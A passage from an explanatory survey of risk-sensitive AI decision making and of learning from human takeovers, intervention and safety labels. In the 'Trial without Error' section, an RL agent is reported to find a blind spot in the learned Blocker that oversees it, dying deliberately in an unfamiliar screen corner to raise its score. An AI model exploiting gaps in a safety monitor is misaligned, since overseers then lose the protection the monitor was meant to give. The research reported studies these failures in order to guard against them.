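The maximum is at the boundary of the worst cases, which is x = 1 for a folder with a 1% chance of being the only copy and α = 10%. The outcome falls 51 below that boundary with probability 1%, so the result is 1 − 0.51/0.1 = −4.1. This is the average over the worst 10% of cases, made up of the 1% in which the owner loses her work and 9% in which she gains some space.

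CVaR belongs to a family that mathematicians call coherent risk measures. If Z is an uncertain cost and ρ(Z) its risk, a coherent measure obeys four rules:

- If Z never costs more than Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- A certain extra cost a raises the risk by exactly a: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Multiplying every cost by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Taking two risks together is never worse than the sum of the two taken separately: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

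Every measure that obeys these rules has a useful equivalent form. The person acts as though she had a set P of possible probabilities for what might happen, and judged each action by its expected cost under the worst of them:

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

For CVaR at 10%, P contains every reweighting that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it really is. The chance of losing the folder can therefore rise from 1% to 10%, which gives a worst-case average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, as before. The size of the set represents the person's attitude to risk. If it contains only the true probabilities, she is risk-neutral and goes by averages, and if it contains all possible probabilities, she considers only the worst outcome.

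The same form covers people who don't know the odds. People offered a prize for drawing a red ball strongly prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, and they still prefer it when the prize is for drawing a black ball instead. Allowing for any mixture in the unknown urn and expecting the worst one each time would explain this pattern, known as the Ellsberg paradox, whereas a single probability of drawing red from that urn can't explain both choices.

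Coherent risk measures fit real people less well when the stakes change. Under the scaling rule, a person who accepts a gamble for pennies must accept the same gamble for thousands. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious at higher stakes when the money was real, so a coherent model needs a cost function that grows faster than the amount of money.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, aims to describe how people choose, not how they should. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and losses weigh more than equal gains. They also distort probabilities, for example by paying more to cut a risk from 10% to zero than from 20% to 10%. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration, in which people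 chose between two programmes against an epidemic expected to kill 600. When told how many people would be saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told how many would die under the same options, 78% preferred the gamble.

When an agent asks permission before it acts, the wording of its question can affect the answer. The same person may respond differently to "Delete this to gain 40 GB?" and "Delete this or tonight's backup will fail?", even if both questions are about the same folder, so neither reply would be a pure measure of how much risk she accepts.

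### Narrowing down a person's attitude from her behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people minimise expected cost. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues drop that assumption and try to infer the set P instead. They start with every possible probability distribution and use each demonstration to rule some out.

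Suppose a woman is driving behind a car that will soon either brake or keep going. The ideal gap is 6 car lengths if it brakes and 2 if it doesn't, and her penalty is the square of the difference between her gap and the ideal one. If she believed the car would brake with probability q and wanted to minimize her average penalty, her best gap would be 2 + 4q car lengths.

She chooses 3 car lengths. The method first finds the probabilities of braking that would make this her best choice. Here the only one is q = 25%, which gives her gap an expected cost of 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. If her set contained a higher probability, the worst-case cost of this gap would be above 3, and she could have reduced it by dropping back. The method therefore discards every probability above 25%. Had she chosen 5 car lengths, the same reasoning would have discarded every probability below 75%.

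At 4 car lengths the method reveals nothing, because her cost is 4 whether or not the car brakes, so her choice looks equally good under every probability of braking. She may be sure that the chance is even, or she may have no idea and be hedging against both possibilities. Her behaviour here is the same in both cases, but it could differ greatly between them in another situation.

The robot also can't tell from the driver's choice of 3 car lengths whether her set contains only 25% or every probability from zero to 25%, because the lower probabilities don't affect a choice that guards against braking. To find the lower end, the robot would have to see her in a situation where the worse outcome is that the car ahead keeps going, for instance because other drivers then cut into the gap.

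*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) proves that with unlimited demonstrations the method predicts the person's actions exactly. This requires that she always chooses optimally, that the demonstrations cover the whole range of situations in question, and that her costs are known and curve upwards as the squared costs above do. Even then, parts of her set that never affect her actions can remain unknown. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, the prediction error fell steeply within about ten demonstrations.

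Real drivers make mistakes, and the pruning method cannot restore a probability it has discarded. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if a cautious driver relaxed halfway through the demonstrations, their method would keep treating her as cautious. Singh and colleagues' later version uses the noisily rational model, so an odd choice only makes some sets less likely. This version loses the guarantee, but it tolerates human error and can model drivers who plan several moves ahead.

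### The driving experiments

Both teams tested their methods on ten people who drove a simulated car behind an erratic leader and had to follow as closely as possible without hitting it. In Majumdar and colleagues' version, participants used a joystick, and the leader picked a new speed or direction every two seconds, with a 2.5% chance of a sharp slowdown. A timer on the screen showed when each change was coming. The most cautious driver dropped back just before each change and closed up again afterwards, while the most relaxed one stayed close throughout.

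After one minute of training data per person, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten participants, by up to about 30%. For one of the other two, its average error was 11.6, compared with 5.6 for the risk-neutral model. The inferred set for that person still covered almost all possible probabilities, so the model predicted that the person would prepare for nearly anything.

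Singh and colleagues used a realistic driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car had a 30% chance each of doing nothing, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. On a separate minute of driving, the risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted following distance for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of 10.6%.

The biggest improvement was for a driver who kept about 6 car lengths back. The inferred set put the probability of braking at roughly 50% to 85%. When the cars came close together, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the driver would brake, with a probability of about 89%, whereas the risk-neutral model mostly predicted movements that would have closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model erred mainly when the cars were 5 or 6 lengths apart and it predicted more caution than the driver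 showed. The two models did about equally well for a driver who kept about 3 lengths back and whose set showed no particular bias.

These results show that a model of caution can improve predictions from very little data. They are weaker evidence that the method measures people's attitude to risk. Nobody told the participants the leader's probabilities, but the risk-neutral model assumed that they used the true ones. That model would also have mispredicted a risk-neutral driver who wrongly believed that the leader braked 70% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from allowing for mistaken beliefs.

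Values raise a similar difficulty. A driver may keep her distance because she expects the car ahead to brake or because she particularly hates collisions. When the costs are also unknown, the original pruning approach constrains only the products of each probability and each cost weight, and Singh and colleagues can separate the two only approximately. The results for their most cautious driver are somewhat reassuring. The risk-neutral and risk-sensitive models assigned this driver very similar cost weights but made very different predictions, so changing the weights alone was evidently not enough to explain the behaviour.

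### Choosing situations that reveal more

More driving doesn't necessarily narrow the set, because a person who keeps choosing 3 car lengths in the same situation supports the same conclusion every time. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) say such redundant demonstrations are why the participant's set stayed almost unrestricted. They propose that the robot should influence what happens next. In their setting the robot drives the leading car, so it can do this by deciding when to brake.

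The method records the direction in which each useful demonstration cut into the set. Before its next manoeuvre, the robot simulates possible human responses to each option and calculates the direction in which each response would cut. It then favours manoeuvres that would cut in directions unlike those already recorded. The choice remains partly random because the robot cannot predict the person's response with certainty.

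The team compared active choice with ordinary random disturbances on six simulated systems, each with its own simulated expert, in 30 runs of 100 steps. Active choice reduced the prediction error faster and made the results vary less between runs. The test with human drivers is much weaker evidence for the method. The team did not compare driving with and without active choice, because people change their style between sessions. Instead, they checked what their method would have preferred during one continuous session in which the leader's manoeuvres were random. At the most informative moment, it would have only slightly preferred accelerating, with a probability of 42%, to keeping its speed, with a probability of 38%.

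The approach assumes that the person's attitude to risk stays fixed while the robot investigates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to the disturbances they observe. For example, a driver has good reason to keep further back when the car ahead starts to behave more erratically. Using the approach on a road could also be unsafe, because the car may have to create dangerous situations with its manoeuvres to find out how the driver behind handles them.

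### Three explanations for one refusal

A coding agent may need to vary the questions it asks, and it can often do so more safely than a car can vary its speed. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder that it thinks has a 1% chance of being the only copy. At the usual values of +1 for deleting a duplicate and −50 for deleting the only copy, deletion has an expected value of +0.49, but the user refuses.

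She may believe that the chance of a loss is above 2%, say 5%, because the agent has misjudged folders before. She may accept the agent's 1% but put the loss above 99, so that a 1% chance of losing that much outweighs a 99% chance of gaining 1. Or she may accept both of the agent's numbers and judge the deletion by the average of its worst 10% of cases, which is −4.1.

The agent's future behaviour depends on which explanation it adopts. If it decides she is worried about the odds, it will check the next folder more thoroughly and delete it once it is confident that the chance really is 1%. That would be a serious mistake if her reason was the size of the loss. If it decides she is generally cautious, it may start avoiding small risks everywhere, such as a cheap train ticket with a tight connection, when she only wanted to protect her work.

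Someone who judges by the worst 10% of outcomes will approve deletion only when the chance of loss is below about 0.2%. Someone who goes by averages and puts the loss at 509 has exactly the same limit, so the two would give identical answers for every folder, whatever its chance of being the only copy. More answers about the same kind of folder therefore won't distinguish them, and the agent has to vary something other than that chance.

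| Why she refuses | The agent proves that the chance is 1% | The agent proposes a different risk: a proven 1% chance of losing something she values at 50, for a gain of 1 | The agent asks about 1,000 such folders as a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes the chance is 5% | Approves | Approves | Refuses |
| She puts the loss at 200 | Refuses | Approves | Refuses |
| She judges by the worst 10% of cases | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |

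The agent could separate the explanations by first showing her its record with similar folders, as proof of the odds, and then seeing how she handles a different kind of risk, where she could lose only money or time. Asking her reason directly would be quicker, if she knows it.

As the last column shows, a cautious person can approve a thousand deletions after refusing one. This is because the share of folders lost becomes more predictable as the batch grows, if the chances are independent. With 100 folders, the worst 10% of cases involve about three losses and a total of −54, so she still refuses. With 1,000, they involve just under 16 losses, but the gains from the other folders bring the total to about +190.

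This may be sensible for a portfolio of investments. For folders that are people's only copies, it would mean approving a plan that destroys about ten of them on average. An agent that has inferred a risk attitude from single decisions also needs to know whether the person would apply it to each decision or to the total. If the owner of each folder matters separately, the agent should apply the risk attitude to each folder.

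### Whose attitude the agent should adopt

Even if developers could measure a user's attitude to risk perfectly, they would still have to decide whether the agent should share it. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and takes the risks she would take. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer has set or tightly limited, and the user picks the tool that suits her.

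The case for a proxy is strongest when the agent acts in the user's name. An assistant that sends bold emails on behalf of a timid person misrepresents her even if the emails succeed. Clatterbuck and colleagues also imagine a financial adviser who secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins. The client has lost nothing if she cares only about money, but if she values security in itself, the adviser deprived her of it while the bet was running.

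The case for a tool starts from the fact that people's caution can defeat their own aims. A saver who always picks the safest investment will probably retire with much less than one who accepts some risk, so deferring to her on each choice may go against what she wants for her retirement. Financial advisers commonly deal with this by offering a few ready-made portfolios. In an example that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014 with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one 10% a year with a maximum loss of 44%. The client can understand that choice without stating her attitude to risk as a number, and none of the portfolios offered consists entirely of stocks.

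A proxy also depends on good measurements, and the usual method, a questionnaire about imaginary gambles, is poor. Holt and Laury compared imaginary gambles with the same gambles for real money. People were more cautious with real money and grew more cautious as the stakes rose, but their caution in imaginary gambles hardly changed. An agent that set its attitude to risk from a questionnaire would therefore tend to take more risk than its user wants, especially when the stakes are high.

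In a later review, Holt and Laury found that even the ranking of people from most to least risk-averse changes with the method used to measure it. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found more consistency in a large German survey. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and money correlated at about 0.5, and one underlying factor accounted for around 60% of the variation. So a general measure of someone's attitude to risk is useful, but an agent that has learned how much risk someone accepts when investing shouldn't assume they will accept the same risk with their files.

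Clatterbuck and colleagues favour an approach close to the tool. The user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the system assigns her to one of five broad classes, from people who would reach the airport six hours before an international flight to people who would arrive one hour before. The agent then makes small adjustments in each area based on her real choices there, and does not apply them to other areas. The proposal avoids false precision, but nobody has yet shown that it works better than the alternatives, and the initial rating is itself a self-report. Other options fall between this and full deference, such as a proxy that copies its user only within limits.

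A developer who fixes the agent's attitude to risk can still use human feedback to teach it what people value. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agent that learns its reward from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. The developer chooses a fraction α, and at every step the agent plans for the worst α of the situations that might come next. Because this caution compounds with each step, a setting that sounds moderately cautious can become extreme over a long task. With α at 10%, the plan focuses on about 1% of possible futures after two steps.

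Such caution is also slow to learn, because the agent sees few examples of the rare cases that matter. Chen and colleagues' bound on how much performance the agent loses while learning grows by a factor of √(1/α) with each extra step, or about 3.2 when α is 10%, so ten extra steps multiply it by 100,000. For a simpler version of the problem, in which the agent already knows the reward, they prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth in the hardest cases. The work is purely theoretical, and the agent learns nothing from the comparisons about how much caution people want.

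Under either design, other people's interests limit how far the agent should defer to its user. Some drivers are happy to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit and cut across lanes, and Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should not copy them. When a decision affects several people, or someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues for adopting the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. On a shared disk, the folder may belong to a colleague who never spoke to the agent. The user's willingness to take risks may be a good guide to handling her own files, but it does not entitle the agent to take risks with the colleague's files.

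## Learning from human takeovers and occasional safety labels

A person can protect a colleague's files by watching the agent and stopping it before it deletes them, without measuring anyone's attitude to risk. Each intervention also gives the agent an example of what not to do. People already supervise many machines this way, so collecting these examples takes little extra effort, as long as somebody keeps watching and the agent can work out what the person meant.

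### Blocking catastrophes in three video games

A reinforcement-learning agent normally has to cause an accident, or something like it, before it learns to avoid one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent that first accident by having a person check every action the agent proposes. If she considers an action catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even at the start of training, she substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The system records each proposed action and whether she blocked it, and a neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate her decisions. Once the Blocker performs well on examples held back from its training, it replaces her permanently.

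The team tested the scheme on three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. Two of the researchers supervised the agents for about 4.5 hours per game, with the games slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
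| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Over 10,000 catastrophes, about one per 200 frames | About one per 10,000 frames |

A second group of agents had the same human supervision at first, but afterwards received only a penalty for each catastrophe, with nothing to block it. They never stopped causing catastrophes, although in Pong the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain from a game. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe that the Blocker then prevented. While the agent kept learning, it did so about once in 80 games. With learning switched off, the rate fell to about once in 330 games, and to zero if the agent also always chose its top-rated action. Random exploration therefore could not explain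 most of the attempts. An agent that avoids a danger stops seeing examples of it, and further training overwrites what it had learned. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, matters even more over an agent's whole lifetime. The Blocker did not forget because its training had ended.

In Road Runner, the agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by struggling through the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The picture there looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to what it had been without oversight. An agent that explores at random will tend to find any Blocker mistakes that let it score more.

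The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the death rate was 20 times lower. This suggests that the quality of the labels mattered at least as much as their number.

A person could avert all three catastrophes at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A person who blocks only actions that look immediately dangerous will not prevent that kind of failure, and neither will a network that imitates her.

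### Why a careful agent takes longer to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time their scheme needs as

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a human had to watch for a little over four hours to collect 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. Attempts were this frequent because an untrained agent keeps steering into the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

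Training a Blocker takes a lot of human time when the agent is already fairly safe, as is usual after deployment, because the supervisor spends almost all of that time confirming that harmless actions are harmless. In a more varied game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching it would take a year or more. They suggest having agents seek out dangers early, asking people to explain what made an action catastrophic, and calling the person only near danger or in unfamiliar territory.

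### What a takeover can mean

A block in Saunders and colleagues' games had a fixed meaning because the supervisors had agreed on what counted as a catastrophe. A takeover in ordinary use is more ambiguous. If the workshop robot is driving straight towards a stack of boxes and the woman grabs a joystick and steers it left for three seconds, the robot could draw at least three different lessons.

| Reading of the takeover | Lesson for the robot | Main weakness |
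|---|---|---|
| Action label | At this spot, steer exactly as she did | Her steering may be clumsy, or one of several good options |
| Criticism of what came before | The last few moments were bad | It gives no alternative and may blame the wrong moment |
| Preference | Here, steering left is better than going straight | It does not show how much better, or whether stopping would be better still |

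Imitation methods such as HG-DAgger train the robot to copy the person's actions during a takeover. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RLIF that instead treats the takeover as criticism. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover starts, so it can learn from a person who steers badly as long as she intervenes at sensible moments. Another method, Sirius, also treats a takeover as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot, and weights the recorded experience accordingly.

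A human takeover can teach a robot what to do, but to update its risk estimate, the robot also needs to know why the person took over. The reason may have nothing to do with danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks, for a total of about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a separate reference policy on each task and used its value estimates to judge the robot's behaviour. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but people tended to step in after progress had stalled or gone backwards.

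A model based on recent progress also predicted new takeovers better than one based on single bad actions, although neither was accurate. The progress model caught 61% of the real interventions, compared with 45% for the other, and 17.5% of its alarms were correct, compared with 11%. The study reveals little about how people react to danger, because the tasks involved little that could break and participants were supposed to judge whether the robot was succeeding. It does show that many takeovers happen because the robot is too slow rather than unsafe.

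Suppose the robot estimates a 2% chance of a hazard at some spot, and the woman takes over in 90% of cases where there is one. If she also takes over in 8% of harmless cases because the robot is stalling, a takeover should raise the estimate to 19%. A robot that assumes she does this in only 1% of harmless cases will raise its estimate to 65%, and after enough stalls it will treat much of the workshop as dangerous.

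### What it means when nobody intervenes

In the Blocker's training data, every action that nobody blocked already counted as safe. In 2020, Spencer and colleagues proposed Expert Intervention Learning, which learns both from takeovers and from a person's decision to leave the robot alone. Broadly, it constrains the robot's value estimates so that behaviour the person lets pass should score above her threshold of tolerance and behaviour just before a takeover should score below it.

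This reading treats inaction as weak approval. A person who allows a robot to take a slow route has shown that the route is good enough, but not that it is the best one. Even weak approval helps the robot estimate risk. Suppose the workshop robot passes a new machine and estimates a 10% chance of a hazard. If an attentive supervisor would stop it on 80% of passes with a hazard and 5% of passes without one, a single pass without a stop lowers the estimate to 2.3%.

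The result changes greatly if the supervisor may not be watching. Suppose two robots each observe ten quiet passes, and both assume she watches half the time. The first assumes her attention comes and goes at random from one pass to the next, and its estimate falls to 0.09%. The second assumes a 50% chance that she left the room before the first pass and never returned, and its estimate falls only to 6.5%. The first robot counts the quiet passes as ten separate approvals, even though a single absence could explain them all.

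Inaction also reveals little when the supervisor cannot see a hazard, when the harm appears months later, or when events move too fast for her to respond. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to process one observation, but their average in Pong was 0.8 seconds. An action that causes harm within half a second will look approved even if she objects to it.

One way to avoid constant supervision is to show people recordings. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) has a person review short segments of the agent's behaviour and, where she sees a mistake, give a better action at that point. If the whole segment is fine, she can leave it alone. The agent then adjusts its values until her action is valued above every alternative by a set margin. For example, if she chose braking, which the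 agent values at 3, over driving on, which it values at 5, a margin of 1 gives a loss of (5 + 1) − 3 = 3. The loss falls to zero once the agent values braking at least 1 higher than driving on.

Ordinary reinforcement learning then spreads the effect of these corrections to other states, using a reward that the designers know to be imperfect. Jiang and colleagues hope that mistakes in the reward and mistakes in the corrections will occur in different situations, so that each signal can compensate for the other. In Atari games and simulated motorway driving, they report better results from combining the two signals than from using either alone. In states without a correction, the action preferred by a recent copy of the agent serves as the label. This reduces the reviewer's work and makes training more stable, but it also reinforces whatever the agent was already doing around hazards the reviewer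 never saw.

### Blind spots

An agent gets contradictory signals about some hazards because it can't tell different situations apart. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call these hazards the agent's blind spots and study how it can learn to predict them from people's feedback. Blind spots often appear when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world and encounters something the simulator left out.

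Suppose the workshop robot carries sealed boxes that look alike to its camera, and one in ten contains glass. The woman can read the labels, so she takes the controls whenever the robot swings a box of glass too fast but ignores the same movement with other boxes. The same action, in what looks to the robot like the same situation, therefore leads to a takeover only 10% of the time. If the robot learns from the more common response, it will treat the movement as safe and the takeovers as mistakes.

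A robot that keeps the rate instead of the majority verdict can do better. If swinging fast gains 1 and breaking the glass loses 50, as with the folder, then a 10% chance of breakage is about five times the acceptable limit, so the robot should move every box slowly until it can tell them apart. It would still have to rule out that the woman was taking over at random, most simply by asking her what was in the boxes she rescued.

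The top right corner in Road Runner was a different kind of blind spot, because the image was detectably unusual but the Blocker had never learned how to respond to it. A novelty detector could have flagged the corner, but it would not help with the boxes, which look entirely familiar.

### Finding the step that made a run unsafe

A takeover shows roughly when something went wrong, but many safety judgements come only at the end, as when the owner looks at her tidied disk and says the job was not done safely. The agent then has to work out which of its many actions caused the harm, a problem called credit assignment.

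Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a model on whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, each with a single label of "safe" or "unsafe". The model gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the probability that the trajectory is safe is the product of these scores:

P(safe) = score₁ × score₂ × … × score_T

Each step's score is the probability that the trajectory is still safe after that step, divided by the same probability before it. Suppose a three-step trajectory has scores of 0.99, 0.40 and 0.98. Multiplying the scores gives running probabilities of 0.99, 0.396 and 0.388, so the trajectory has a 39% chance of being safe. On a logarithmic scale, where products become sums, the second step accounts for 97% of the loss.

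The label on one trajectory cannot identify the second step as the unsafe one, because assigning the 0.40 to any other step gives the same product, so the model has to compare many trajectories. If the first and third actions also occur in safe runs and the second occurs mostly in unsafe ones, the model fits the labels better when it attributes the risk to the second. It cannot separate the effects of two actions that always occur together. The model also keeps a summary of the run so far, because the effects of actions can add up, and an action that is harmless early may be unsafe later.

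The logarithms of the scores can then serve as a cost for each step, and an ordinary constrained learning method can train the policy. Low and Kumar require the average sum of the logarithms to be at least log 0.9, or −0.105. The example trajectory totals −0.95, so a policy that regularly behaved this way would fall far below the limit.

In tests on 12 simulated control tasks, a run was safe if its total cost stayed within 25. The method had no access to the costs or the limit, but its policies kept their average cost under 25 in all 12 tasks. A simpler model that estimated the costs and the limit directly failed in several tasks. For a one-legged hopping robot, its average cost was 284, compared with 17 for the step-by-step scores. Safety came with lower reward in some tasks. The simulated half-cheetah earned about a fifth less than it did with a method that knew the true costs. In other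 tasks, the average cost was close to the limit. A walking robot averaged 24.1 across eight training runs that varied by about 4, so some of those runs probably exceeded the limit.

The model assigned most of the blame to the steps just after the total cost passed 25. This accounts for the label, which changed at that point, but it is a poor measure of harm because each of the earlier costly steps did just as much damage. A designer who wants the agent to reduce harm, not just stay under a threshold, would need graded labels.

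A script that could read the hidden costs, not a person, applied the rule to every trajectory without errors. In eight of the tasks, the method used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trajectories. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 33 hours to label 4,000. The results therefore show that the model can locate blame when labels are perfect and plentiful, whereas labels from people contain errors and are scarce.

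Multiplying the scores also means that a later action can never make a trajectory safer, because no score can exceed 1. Low and Kumar argue that this suits most dangerous settings, where nobody can undo the harm. The assumption fits a case like a broken vase, but the model cannot represent the repair when an agent deletes a folder and promptly restores it from a backup.

### Extending one takeover into the predicted future

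An agent can link a takeover to the later accident it prevented, rather than trace a judgement back to its cause. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, do this with a simulated car. Before the car acts, a model predicts its path over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept the same steering and acceleration. The supervisor sees this path on a screen and takes over if it ends in a collision.

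Her intervention then generates several training examples. At each of the first L predicted positions, the car records that her action is better than the one it had proposed. It learns from these pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ(β log π(her action) − β log π(its own action))

where π is the probability the car's policy gives to an action in that position, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor, here 0.1. The loss falls as her action becomes more probable relative to the car's. The car also directly imitates what she did at the positions where she was really driving.

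The predictions partly fill the gap that careful people leave in the data by supplying the positions just before a crash without an actual crash. But the driver steered in response to where the car was, so her steering becomes less appropriate the further ahead the car applies it.

Cai and colleagues prove that the gap in performance between the person and the car is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

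where ε measures how imperfectly the car has learned from the pairs, δ_pref how far the recorded preferences differ from what she would really do in those positions, and δ_dist how far the positions in the data differ from those the car visits by itself. A longer horizon L lowers δ_dist and raises δ_pref. In the driving task the best choice was four steps, or 0.4 seconds, and longer horizons eventually made the car worse.

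With a real person supervising, the team compared several methods after 10,000 steps of training. The person alone completed 95% of the test drives.

| Method | How it uses takeovers | Steps driven by the person | Success when driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | Preferences at predicted positions, plus imitation | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Raises the value of human actions | 49% | 46% |
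| ThriftyDAgger | Imitation, with help requested in new or risky situations | 32% | 45% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Imitation with extra weight on takeovers | 52% | 23% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Constraints from takeovers and inaction | 69% | 1% |

The last row suggests that human inaction, read as "good enough," teaches an agent little when it has to learn a difficult skill quickly. But the row covers only one task and a short training period, so it doesn't show that inaction carries no information.

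Another test replaced the human supervisor with a trained network. The full method had a success rate of 81%, which fell to 42% without the preferences. When the car instead imitated the supervisor's action at the predicted positions as if it were correct, the rate was 36%. The supervisor's steering was apparently not quite right for those positions, but it was better than continuing towards the collision. These results favour treating a takeover as a preference, at least when the agent applies it beyond the moment it happened. All the experiments were in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

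### How good people's corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings contradict that assumption. The researchers scored each human action by dividing the number of steps the robot would need to finish the task after that action by the number it would need after the best possible action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers averaged 3.16. About 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the robot further from its goal.

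Reading a correction as a preference for the human's action over the robot's has the same problem. The human's action was better in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and the low end is barely above chance.

However, these scores measure speed towards a goal, so a supervisor who correctly pulls a robot arm away from something fragile may score badly. People also take over in the middle of the robot's mistake, often from an awkward position, whereas they can start a demonstration wherever they like. The scores are good evidence that takeovers are poor examples of technique, but not that people misjudge danger.

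Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the human corrections differed from what the robot eventually learned to do. In the same states, the finished policy's actions had at least as high a value as the human actions, although people and policy succeeded about equally often overall. The researchers attribute the difference to tasks with several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A supervisor who can't see which solution the robot is developing may keep steering it towards the other, and a robot that copies her faithfully can end up hesitating between them.

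The Q-OIL method treats a human takeover as a suggestion about where to explore. The robot receives a small bonus for the steps the person controlled, which makes it more likely to try similar behaviour and find out whether it works. The task reward still determines what the robot finally learns.

A simple bonus would backfire. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards, so if a takeover is worth an extra 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the state just before it also gains about 0.5. That is the state in which the robot was stuck. It would learn to get stuck, because getting stuck leads to a rescue. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

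task estimate: reward + γ × (task estimate of the next state)

optimistic estimate: reward + bonus + γ × (task estimate of the next state)

The robot chooses actions with the optimistic estimate, but the bonus never enters the task estimate, so it cannot spread back to the estimates for earlier steps. As takeovers become rare, the bonus appears in a shrinking share of the training data and has less influence. In the team's tests, a version with a single estimate got steadily worse as the bonus increased, while Q-OIL performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

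On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's reported success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controls a two-armed robot. The robot then put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50% of attempts, whereas a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning never completed the whole task. Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during this training, compared with 36 for the combination. Only one person supervised the three-task experiment, so the results don't show how well the method works with different supervisors on real hardware.

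### Deciding how much weight a correction deserves

Other robotics teams reached a similar position in 2026 and disagree mainly about what should determine the strength of a correction. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, let the robot's own value estimates decide. Each takeover becomes a preference for the human action over the one the robot had proposed, with a weight of

weight = σ(value of her action − value of the robot's current action)

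The weight is 0.5 if the human's choice and the robot's are equally good, rises towards 1 if the human's is better, and falls once the robot has found a better one. In states where people have not intervened, training pushes the weight towards zero.

The OHP-RL experiment most informative about risk changed how the supervisor intervened. Normally she moved the robot arm towards a good position for picking up and placing a sandbag. In the altered version, she only moved it away from danger, as many people would naturally do. The success rate of OHP-RL fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a method that relies more on imitation fell from 66% to 30%. Imitating these takeovers teaches a robot to retreat, but a robot that learns preferences from them can learn that retreating was better than what it had been doing.

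The weighting has a drawback when safety and success conflict. The value estimates come from a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so they contain no separate measure of harm. In Mo and colleagues' first task, robots had to press a bell from above, and those trained without preferences tended to approach from the side. If a sideways press also rings the bell, the value estimates do not penalize it, and the correction gets less weight even though it is the only evidence of a hazard. Keeping a separate cost function, as safe reinforcement learning does, would avoid this.

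Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use the consistency of people's corrections instead. A model predicts the average correction and its spread in every direction of movement, and the robot pays for deviating from the average in proportion to

(deviation / spread)²

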